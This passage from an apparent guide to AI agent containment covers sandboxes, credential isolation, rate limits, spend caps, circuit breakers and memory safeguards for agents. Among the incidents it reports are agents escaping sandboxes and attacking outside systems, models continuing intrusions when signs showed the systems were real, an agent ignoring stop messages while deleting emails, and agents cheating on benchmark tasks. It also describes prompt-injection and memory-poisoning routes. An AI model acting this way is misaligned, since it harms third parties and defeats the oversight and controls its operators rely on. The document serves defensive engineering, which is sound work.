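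That figure measures interruptions, not security, though the two are connected. Users who approve nearly every prompt aren't providing much protection, so replacing most prompts with an enforced limit probably sacrifices little security. The remaining weakness is that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

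Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic ran the first version entirely inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had chosen and a settings folder. No process outside the virtual machine was authorized to grant the agent an exception. Of the six main isolation mechanisms, two are outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

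Under this design, the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, including the agent that could have helped the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It judges the added security risk to be minimal, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can reach.

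Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, from the virtual machine to the host because some of them need to reach programs there, such as databases. The company now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit. The virtual machine doesn't confine them, much as the Codex sandbox doesn't confine other providers' tools.

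Anthropic concludes from the three designs that isolation should be stronger when the user is less able to supervise the agent. That seems right for choosing between Claude Code's design and Cowork's, but it can't be the only consideration. Even an expert can't watch an agent that runs overnight, and an expert's machine often holds more valuable credentials than an office worker's.

The sandbox also has to be in place before the agent's software reads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. It fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading project settings.

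### Keeping credentials outside

In the phishing exercise described earlier, Claude Code could leak an employee's cloud credentials because they were in a file it could read. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain, a protected store for passwords, and they never enter the virtual machine.

The protection this gives is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on what the code tries to do. Let *K* be the secret key, *X* everything the code in the sandbox can read, and *Y* everything it sends out. Write *I(K; X)* for the amount of information that *X* carries about *K*. Since the code computes *Y* from *X*, and perhaps some random numbers,

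*I(K; Y)* ≤ *I(K; X)*.

If *X* carries no information about the key, neither can *Y*. Encoding, encryption or clever prompting can't change this, whether the threat is a careless user, a misaligned model or an attacker. The condition is hard to meet because *X* includes every reply that comes in from outside, so an error message that happens to print the key would break the guarantee.

An agent may still need to use a credential that it can't see. The shop can run a small service outside the sandbox that receives the agent's refund request, checks it, adds the payment key and forwards the request to the payment company. The agent can't steal the key, but it could still misuse it through the service, so the permission rules have to prevent that.

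Cowork's virtual machine receives its own credential, a token with reduced access that lasts for a single session. Code inside the machine could leak this token, but that would do less harm than leaking the user's credentials, because Anthropic can cancel the token without cancelling the user's own access.

### An allowed address is a set of functions

Few useful agents can work without a network, so most egress controls allow outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own API, the service through which software uses Claude, because the product can't work without it. That API also stores files for any Anthropic account. An outside researcher reported that an attacker could use it to move files from a user's workspace into the attacker's own account. The proxy allowed the transfer because the API's address was on the list.

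Anthropic concluded that an allowlist grants capabilities, because the agent can use every function available at an allowed address. The shop would face the same problem if it allowed all requests to its payment company's address. It might intend to allow only refunds, but the agent may also be able to change bank details and export customer records through that address.

The repaired proxy also forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with someone else's key fails. Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could therefore presumably tamper with the proxy.

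Isolation also obstructs the owner's defences. Companies install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which appeared as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between confining an agent well and being able to observe it with existing tools.

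### What went wrong in 2026

The Hugging Face incident, described earlier, is the best-documented sandbox failure so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. Its weaknesses were previously unknown flaws in the shared package service.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so its counts are approximate.

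Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. An agent with no legitimate route to success keeps testing its surroundings, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If each run independently has a small probability *q* of finding a gap, the probability that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

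1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1 in 10,000 and 20,000 runs, that comes to about 86%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same calculation shows why a sandbox that survives a few hundred trials may still fail in use. Communication between agents raises the risk, because one agent can share what it discovers with the rest.

No one responded in time either. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know its significance. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

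Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" in descriptions of the event, Common Dreams reported. She blamed faulty reward functions in systems that had been given a task and the access to pursue it, and added that few people understand the limits of sandboxing. This disagreement matters more for how developers should train models than for containment, because a sandbox has to hold regardless of why an agent tries to escape it.

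OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environments had left it on. This was a simpler failure than OpenAI's, because the connection was already open and no isolation software failed.

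The first search missed a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. The models thought the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise, at least at first. When signs appeared that the systems were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

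### What the companies changed

Anthropic says it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of outside testers and applies to itself. Cybersecurity tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should be stored outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation and confirm that each task can be solved.

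They should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should now state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim about the environment may be false. A new classifier also monitors Anthropic's own tests and blocks apparent escape attempts before the tool call runs.

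Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to an external compromise. Configuration errors may therefore be more common than breakouts, although one company's review isn't enough to establish that.

OpenAI concentrated on the connections between systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access that stays on when nobody is using it). It designed the new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to provide access to the internet.

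That requirement exists because blocking direct requests from the sandbox to the internet doesn't isolate the sandbox if it can still send requests to another service that can reach the internet. Confinement then depends on that service behaving correctly. OpenAI's rule requires each path to cross at least two barriers. If each barrier fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If both rely on the same settings file, a single mistake can open both.

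OpenAI has since stopped giving models live internet access during training and has them use a stored copy of the web instead (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). The company also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). Despite Anthropic's good experience with hypervisors, a virtual machine may still fail against a model built and directed to break it.

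Sandboxed containment is the main heading for the research stage in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The fullest press summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors all output from its frontier models at this stage because it concluded that isolation alone can't contain them.

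An incident on September 20 had already tested this combination. A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration fault, and monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. People began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

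A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind these stops. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, or if Control Room itself fails. A halt can't recall data that has already left, and the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide, which took up most of the delay in September.

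These arrangements apply mainly to research. When OpenAI's employees begin to use a new model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, because it needs them to do its job. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring from then on.

### What the guarantee covers

No program the agent writes can have an effect outside the intended set *B* if the configuration states *B* correctly and the isolation software enforces it without flaws. Anthropic's test environments failed the first condition, and OpenAI's July sandbox failed the second. An owner can check the first fairly easily by trying to reach forbidden files and addresses from inside the sandbox before each run. The owner has to judge whether the second holds, because nobody has fully verified the software, and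 that judgement becomes less certain as models get better at finding flaws.

Even when both conditions hold, everything in *B* remains possible. The shop's agent needs to write its report in the shared folder, so it can also fill the report with wrong totals. If the ledger is writable, a faulty script can empty it. Cowork reduces this danger by letting the owner make a folder read-only, or allow writing but forbid deletion. With only deletion forbidden, the agent can still replace a file's contents with nonsense. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the ledger and have an employee compare it with the original before accepting any changes.

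Files also remain after the sandbox in which they were created is shut down. If an employee opens the finished spreadsheet on an ordinary computer and runs a macro that the agent wrote, the macro runs with the employee's access rather than the agent's. Notes that the agent leaves for later runs can similarly carry a planted instruction into those runs.

A basic sandbox doesn't count permitted requests either. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent so many requests to the shared package service that it stopped working on July 4. Limits on each sandbox's processor and memory don't protect a service outside the sandbox, so that service needs its own limit on how many requests it accepts.

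## How do rate limits and quotas bound the damage an agent can do?

A permission check usually judges each call separately, so it can approve the same call thousands of times. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes a clean-up agent that ran with the access token of Malhotra, who works on the systems Anthropic uses to test and merge code. The agent's job was to delete workloads (running computing jobs) that nobody needed. One step in its pipeline returned nothing, so the delete command lost its filter and matched every workload. In 90 seconds the agent deleted about 200 workloads, affecting roughly 20 engineers, and Malhotra's token authorised every deletion.

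A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, and a quota caps the total. Both limit how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices.

### Three ways to count

The simplest rate limit is a fixed window. A counter goes up by one with each action and returns to zero when the window ends. Suppose the counter for the shop's limit of 20 refunds an hour, each up to $100, resets on the hour. The agent can make 20 refunds at 1:59 and another 20 at 2:00. It would obey the limit in both hours but could pay out up to $4,000 in about a minute, twice the most the shop expected to lose in an hour. Scrimba, a coding school, reproduced the effect with a limit of 100 and got 200 requests through.

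*Rate Limiting Strategies*, from the documentation of the software library `limits`, describes a version in which the window opens when the first request arrives. This does little to prevent bursts. With a limit of 20 refunds per window, the agent can make one refund to open the window, 19 just before it closes and 20 just after, so 39 refunds fall close together.

A sliding window counts the actions in the hour up to the present moment, whenever that is. The exact version stores the time of every action. This takes a lot of memory on a busy service, so Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, estimates the count from two fixed windows. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, gives the example of a source that made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Since 45 of the last 60 seconds fall in the previous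 minute, the estimate is

42 × 45/60 + 18 = 49.5 requests.

If the limit is 50, the source has almost reached it. The method assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spread, and in Cloudflare's analysis of 400 million requests it was wrong about only 0.003%. But an agent could exploit that assumption by making 50 requests in the last second of one minute and nearly 50 more during the next, so that almost 100 fall within 60 seconds. A shop that makes a few hundred refunds a day can easily store every timestamp instead.

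The third method is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute, and each action uses one. (These tokens are permits, unrelated to the units of text that language models process.) The check needs only a few lines:

```
tokens = min(b, tokens + r * minutes_since_last_check)
if tokens >= 1:
    tokens = tokens - 1
    run the action
else:
    refuse it
```

At the start of any interval of length *t*, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens. At most *rt* more arrive during the interval, and the agent can't act without one, so

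number of actions ≤ *b* + *rt*.

The bound holds for every interval, so the agent can't exploit the edge of a window. Network engineers have long used the same rule for internet traffic. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) required the data a sender transmits to stay within *rT* + *b* over all time periods. Anthropic's API also uses token buckets, so a customer's capacity refills continuously (Anthropic, *Rate limits*).

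### From a limit to a maximum loss

Let *m* be the most that one action can cost and *T* the time until someone notices the problem and stops the agent. Then

maximum loss = (*b* + *rT*) × *m*.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a bucket of 10 refunds that refills at 2 a minute, caps each refund at $50, and takes 30 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent. The agent can make at most 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 refunds, worth at most $3,500 in total. This limit holds even if an attacker chooses every refund, as long as every refund passes through the counter.

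The shop controls *b*, *r* and *m*, but it has to guess *T* and may guess badly. In OpenAI's September incident, the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A delay that long would allow 310 refunds, for a loss of $15,500. Unless the response is very quick, the refill rate matters more than the bucket size. Over 30 minutes, halving *b* reduces the loss by $250, while halving *r* reduces it by $1,500.

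If nobody notices, the bound keeps growing, by $144,000 a day at this refill rate. With a quota of 40 refunds a day, the agent can cost the shop at most $2,000 that day, however large *T* is. But a daily quota is a fixed window, so an agent that starts shortly before midnight can use two days' allowance in one night.

Malhotra's agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. The same bucket would have limited it to 13 in that time. He estimates that a rate limit would have stopped it after a few tens of deletions. A neighbouring team at Anthropic has since capped hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace, a section of the computing cluster.

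*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a costlier case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling accounts when it encountered a corrupted value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. No attacker was involved. The shop's bucket would have limited the agent to 130 calls in an hour, or about $430 at the same average price per call.

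### Many agents, one budget

If the shop runs *k* agents, each with its own bucket, the maximum loss rises to *k*(*b* + *rT*)*m*, so 20 agents could cost it $70,000 in the half hour. Several agents may fail at once, because those that share a model and a prompt may all react the same way to the same faulty record or malicious message.

The shop therefore needs another bucket for its whole refund account, and a refund should go ahead only if both buckets hold a token. If the shared bucket holds 30 tokens and refills at 6 a minute, the shop can lose at most (30 + 6 × 30) × $50 = $10,500 in half an hour, however many agents it runs. Anthropic similarly lets customers set limits for separate workspaces, but the organisation's limit always applies, even if the workspace limits add up to more. A shared limit is fairly easy to impose when one organisation governs every agent, since it has what Reid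 and colleagues call "unilateral reach over the whole".

An agent must also be unable to choose which allowance its actions count against. Malhotra warns that if callers supply their own names, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can return as "Sachin two" and get a new one. In his design, a proxy outside the agent attaches the identity to each call, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity, so starting more agents doesn't increase the allowance.

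The opposite mistake is to put too many agents under one limit. Cloudflare warns that websites that limit traffic by source could block every user of an AI agent platform, including honest users trying to order a pizza.

Shared budgets can also fail because of timing. Suppose $60 remains and two agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a $50 refund, and together they spend $100. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with sub-agents that ran in parallel and shared a spending limit. They exceeded the limit in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with one, because a lock lets only one agent at a time check and update the balance. Adding a lock is ordinary programming, but developers have to remember to do it. Khan's software makes it harder to forget, because a program that copies a budget or spends it twice does not compile.

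A similar gap can appear when several servers enforce one limit. API7, which makes software for managing API traffic, notes that if its servers synchronise their counts with a delay, they briefly let through more requests than the limit allows. For refunds, a single count kept by the payment service is safer.

### What to count

The number of calls can be a poor measure of harm. One call can email 5,000 customers or, as in Malhotra's case, carry a filter that matches everything. The shop should count recipients for emails, deleted records for database commands and dollars for refunds. It should also count at the resource itself. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, bases its budgets on the tool calls that reach the environment, because the number of steps reported by the agent's software may differ from that count.

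A model provider's rate limits may be too high to contain the damage a customer's agent can do. Anthropic's limit on input text mostly excludes cached text, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute could process 10 million if 80% came from the cache. Its lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2. The runaway accounting agent averaged somewhat over 250 calls a minute, so a limit of that size would not have stopped it. Anthropic says it sets these limits to prevent misuse and manage capacity, and an owner who wants to cap a particular agent's losses has to set lower ones.

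Actions can also use different numbers of tokens. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer networks, gives each tool call its own cost and sets separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. If an action's token cost *w(a)* is proportional to the most harm it can do, so that *h(a)* ≤ *u* · *w(a)* for some fixed amount *u*, then

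total harm ≤ *u* × (*b* + *rT*),

whatever mix of actions the agent chooses. Let one token stand for one dollar, with a bucket of 500 that refills at 100 a minute. The shop can still lose at most $3,500 in 30 minutes, but the agent may now spend it on 70 refunds of $50 or 350 refunds of $10. A $600 refund can't go through at all, because the bucket never holds enough tokens.

Many kinds of harm have no obvious price, so the weights are partly guesswork. It helps to consider how quickly people would discover a mistake. Malhotra's team lets an agent switch a skipped software test back on, since an error there makes the build fail visibly. Skipping a test requires a human, because a bad decision can let a bug through while every check still passes. In the formula, *T* is short for the first mistake and may be very long for the second.

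### Spending caps and spending alerts

A spending alert reduces the loss only if someone reads it and acts. OpenAI's alerts do not stop requests; customers have to turn on a separate hard limit to do that, according to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a consultant's forgotten API key and made more than 60,000 requests overnight, running up a bill of more than $18,000 despite the $7 budget.

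In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that services should cut customers off once they have spent a set amount, unless they opt out. Google Cloud introduced spend caps in July 2026, and Amazon Web Services announced spending limits in September, initially for a limited number of customers. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, despite the usual objection that they don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. He is probably right about an agent that works unattended overnight, but an online shop in the middle of a sale might reasonably choose to risk the bill and stay online.

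Even a hard cap can fail to limit an agent's usage. Anthropic warns that a spending limit on a customer's default workspace might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of its hosted agents, although the organisation's overall limit does cover them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) presents software for capping what an agent spends, and its developers found that it had not been enforcing a limit, even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. They recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code.

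If the software checks only past spending, a call can take the total over the cap. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that a budget can't stop a single expensive call from exceeding it, only the calls that follow. If the cap is *C*, each call costs at most *p*, and at most *n* calls can be in progress at once, the final bill stays below *C* + *np*, because new calls start only while recorded spending is below *C*. Limiting simultaneous calls therefore limits the overshoot.

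Software can avoid the overshoot by reserving the highest likely cost before each call and then releasing what the call doesn't use. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse agents' calls while much of the money was unspent. It also worked poorly for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning text that the cap on output length usually doesn't cover.

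### Circuit breakers

A rate limit lets a faulty agent continue as soon as its allowance refills. A circuit breaker pauses the agent when a count crosses a threshold, and a cautious design keeps it paused until a person has reviewed the problem. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, proposes stopping a session after 10, 15 or 30 tool calls, depending on how strict the owner wants to be. Ten calls may be enough to process a refund, but a coding agent can legitimately make hundreds.

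Breakers are especially useful for groups of agents, because each agent's behaviour may look normal on its own. The shop could slow all its agents after 60 refunds in an hour and pause them at 100, which caps the loss at $5,000 for as long as they stay paused. *Agent Contracts* also suggests using breakers to stop the agents downstream of one that exceeds its budget.

Malhotra describes a milder version that only raises an alarm. An agent at Anthropic opened an investigation whenever a test job failed, and one morning the number of investigations per hour rose far above normal, which triggered an alert to an engineer. Every investigation was reasonable on its own, but dozens of the failures came from a single infrastructure fault. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause first, and it opened fewer redundant investigations the next time.

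An attacker may trip a circuit breaker on purpose to stop refunds for everyone. The shop can reduce the disruption by having employees handle refunds while the agents are paused. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that circuit breakers keep a system available by halting runaway agents, but leave tasks unfinished. It lists coordinating budgets across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

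When software refuses an agent's call, it should indicate whether waiting will help. Khan's catalogue covers 110 budget-related issues from 21 open-source agent projects, and 63 of those issues were confirmed overruns. Retry loops are the largest group. Khan searched for such failures, so the catalogue can't show how common they are. Anthropic's ordinary rate-limit errors usually include the number of seconds to wait, while the error for an exhausted monthly cap gives the date when access resumes. An agent that treats the monthly-cap error like an ordinary rate-limit error will keep retrying to no effect.

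### Busy days and single disasters

Legitimate work also comes in bursts. If a delivery accident breaks 300 lamps and every customer writes at once, the shop's original bucket lets the agent pay 10 of them immediately and the last one after 145 minutes. A bucket of 300 would let it pay everyone immediately, but would also raise the maximum loss over half an hour from $3,500 to $18,000. It would be better for an employee to raise the limit for the afternoon. Anthropic's limit on deletions has an override for exceptional cases, which works for people but not inside an agent's session.

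Owners can base limits on normal use. *Trident* (2026), for example, caps how many bits of information untrusted text can contribute to an agent's decisions. Its developers set the caps so that 95% of successful runs without attacks would fit within them. When they replayed recorded runs that included attacks, the caps lowered task completion by 1 to 5 percentage points and the rate of successful attacks by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The reduction in attacks was modest partly because the system's other defences had already stopped most of them.

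Limits may need raising when the model changes. In November 2026, *AGIBenchmark* had to increase two output caps after even its most generous setting cut off successful work by reasoning models.

A rate limit offers almost no protection against a single severe action, because even a bucket with one token lets the agent act once. The formula still holds, but *m* is now the shop's entire savings or the only copy of its order database. The shop has to block such an action or require approval before it runs.

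## What do limits on context and memory prevent?

Limits on context and memory apply to the text the model uses to produce its requests, while permissions, sandboxes and rate limits take effect after it has requested an action.

The shop can limit what its refund agent reads, how much text builds up in one run, and what the agent saves for later runs. If a customer's card number never enters the context, the model can't leak it, and a planted instruction that the model never reads can't steer it. If the harness starts a new run for each customer, it reloads the refund rules, so they can't get lost in hours of conversation. If the agent can't save what customers tell it, one customer's lie can't affect refunds in later runs.

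### Need-to-know reading and the lethal trifecta

When a customer asks about order 5512, need-to-know access limits the lookup tool to returning the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund, instead of the whole customer file. The agent never receives the card number, so it can't leak it, just as it can't leak a key kept outside its sandbox.

Most agents still have to read some text from strangers. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this is dangerous because the harness joins everything into one sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. The "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to collect the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents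 the theft.

The outside channel is easy to overlook, because loading an image or showing the user a link can also send data to an attacker's server. A single tool can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a limit on each session. Let *u* be 1 if the session handles untrusted input, *p* be 1 if it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and *c* be 1 if it can change anything or communicate externally. Otherwise each is 0. The agent may work without supervision only if

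*u* + *p* + *c* ≤ 2.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can limit the assistant to mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's powers can also change during a session. It may browse the web and then open internal files if it loses the ability to communicate before opening them and can't regain it.

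The refund agent always handles untrusted input, since customers can type anything into the chat. It also reads order records and moves money, so under Meta's rule its refunds need an employee's approval or another reliable check.

An agent that stays within the limit can still be unsafe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm together, even without private data. For example, a refund agent with no access to customer data can still pay a false claim. Meta says its rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Saved notes can also get around a rule that applies to one session at a time. One session might read a stranger's email and save a note, which a later session with private data and an outgoing channel might treat as trusted.

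### Letting a sub-agent do the reading

Suppose the refund agent needs to know what a courier's report says. Like CaMeL's quarantined model, a sub-agent with no tools can read the report and fill in a form:

`{"damaged": true, "damage_type": "broken_glass"}`

The harness accepts only true or false in the first field of the sub-agent's message and one of four listed words in the second. An attacker who fully controls the sub-agent can therefore send the main agent only eight different messages, and a developer can test all eight. Adding a free-text comment field would undo this protection, because an attacker could put an instruction in it.

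The form can still contain a false answer. Anthropic warns that developers may trust a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because it comes from their own system, so an injection that affects that output may be trusted too. Facts taken from an untrusted report should stay untrusted after they are entered in the form. The refund function would then treat `damaged: true` as an unverified claim and would still check the price and any earlier refunds.

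### How long runs lose their rules

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a run approaches that limit, most harnesses have a model summarise it, then discard the original and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer hosting it and shut it down, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

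Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains many of the failures, but a model can also violate an instruction that is in its context.

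In wider tests, mostly with small or open models, only 17% of such constraints survived compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, so the choice of model matters a lot, and newer models may do better. Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules didn't explain when the cheating began.

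Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that the model keeps whatever is necessary to continue the task, which it can do without the instructions about what is off limits.

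Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compacting the context into a summary affected the behaviour of seven models. With a policy fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%. It was zero when the summary kept the policy and 38% when it didn't. In a smaller test, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, and the violation rate depended mostly on which model had written the summary. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made the problem worse. Raising the length limit from 15 words to 300 cut the violation rate from 28% to 7%.

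Compaction raised violations of rules that an organisation had set for itself, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. The shop's refund ceiling is the more fragile kind of rule, because no model would apply it without being told.

Agents may follow rules less reliably as their context grows, even if it is never summarized. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but 33% at the sixteenth. The model still included a required incident number every time, so an auditor who checked only for the number would have missed the violations. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rules. These were formatting rules and the models are now old, so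 the evidence that length alone makes agents less likely to follow a refund limit is much weaker than the evidence that compaction can delete the limit.

### Keeping the rules in force

The harness can store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick constraints out of the user's messages as they arrived, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main test. But violations rose to 17% with a forged operator message that purported to replace the policy. Labelling the rule as one that conversation could not override reduced them only to 10%.

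Ending the run sooner also helps. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, about 90% of constraints survived when a 10,000-token history was compacted, but far fewer survived at 100,000 tokens. Compacting earlier may not help, though, because the harness then has to compact more often, and Chen found that violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. The shop can avoid compaction almost entirely by ending the run after each customer.

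A ceiling in the refund function has none of these weaknesses, because the function doesn't read the summary. Yue's harness could likewise have withheld the delete tool until she approved a list of emails. Developers often leave out such controls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research on instruction files for agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Some rules, such as being patient with an upset customer, can only go in the prompt. The best place for those is probably the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which many harnesses don't compact. Chen found no increase in violations when the policy was there.

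### A guarded memory write

A planted instruction that an agent saves to memory can do harm long after it arrives, because the harness loads it again in later sessions. For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier might email a shop to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. If the shop's payment agent saves the new number, the loss may come weeks later, when an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice.

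In a guarded design, the agent only proposes what to save, and the harness writes the entry:

```
topic:    bank account, Brightlamp Ltd
value:    account ending 4471
source:   email 8812, outside sender
trust:    untrusted
expires:  after 20 sessions
status:   quarantined
```

The harness fills in the source and trust fields itself, because the model could follow an instruction in a malicious email to mark that email as trusted. The harness then checks whether the agent may write to that store about that topic. For instance, the refund agent might be allowed to save delivery preferences but not bank details.

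A permitted entry goes into quarantine, where the agent can use it in a draft but can't use it to move money or send data. When an employee asks for a payment, the harness shows them the account number and the email it came from. If they confirm that exact number, the harness saves it again as the employee's own statement. If nobody does, the entry eventually expires. If the shop learns that the email was fake, it can roll back the entry and everything the agent derived from it.

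Rollback depends on labels that stay attached when the agent rewrites its notes. Many memory systems merge old notes to save space, which can turn "an email claims the account ends in 4471" into "the account ends in 4471". Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which merging removed qualifiers such as "an email claims", which limit how a claim may be used, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

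Deleting the note may not be enough either. Servers keep a cache of the model's earlier computations so it doesn't have to process the same text twice. In 25 of 63 cases that Shah and Kathrotia describe, cached material from an abandoned branch of work changed a protected decision even though the text itself was gone. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

### Attacks on memory and the cost of stopping them

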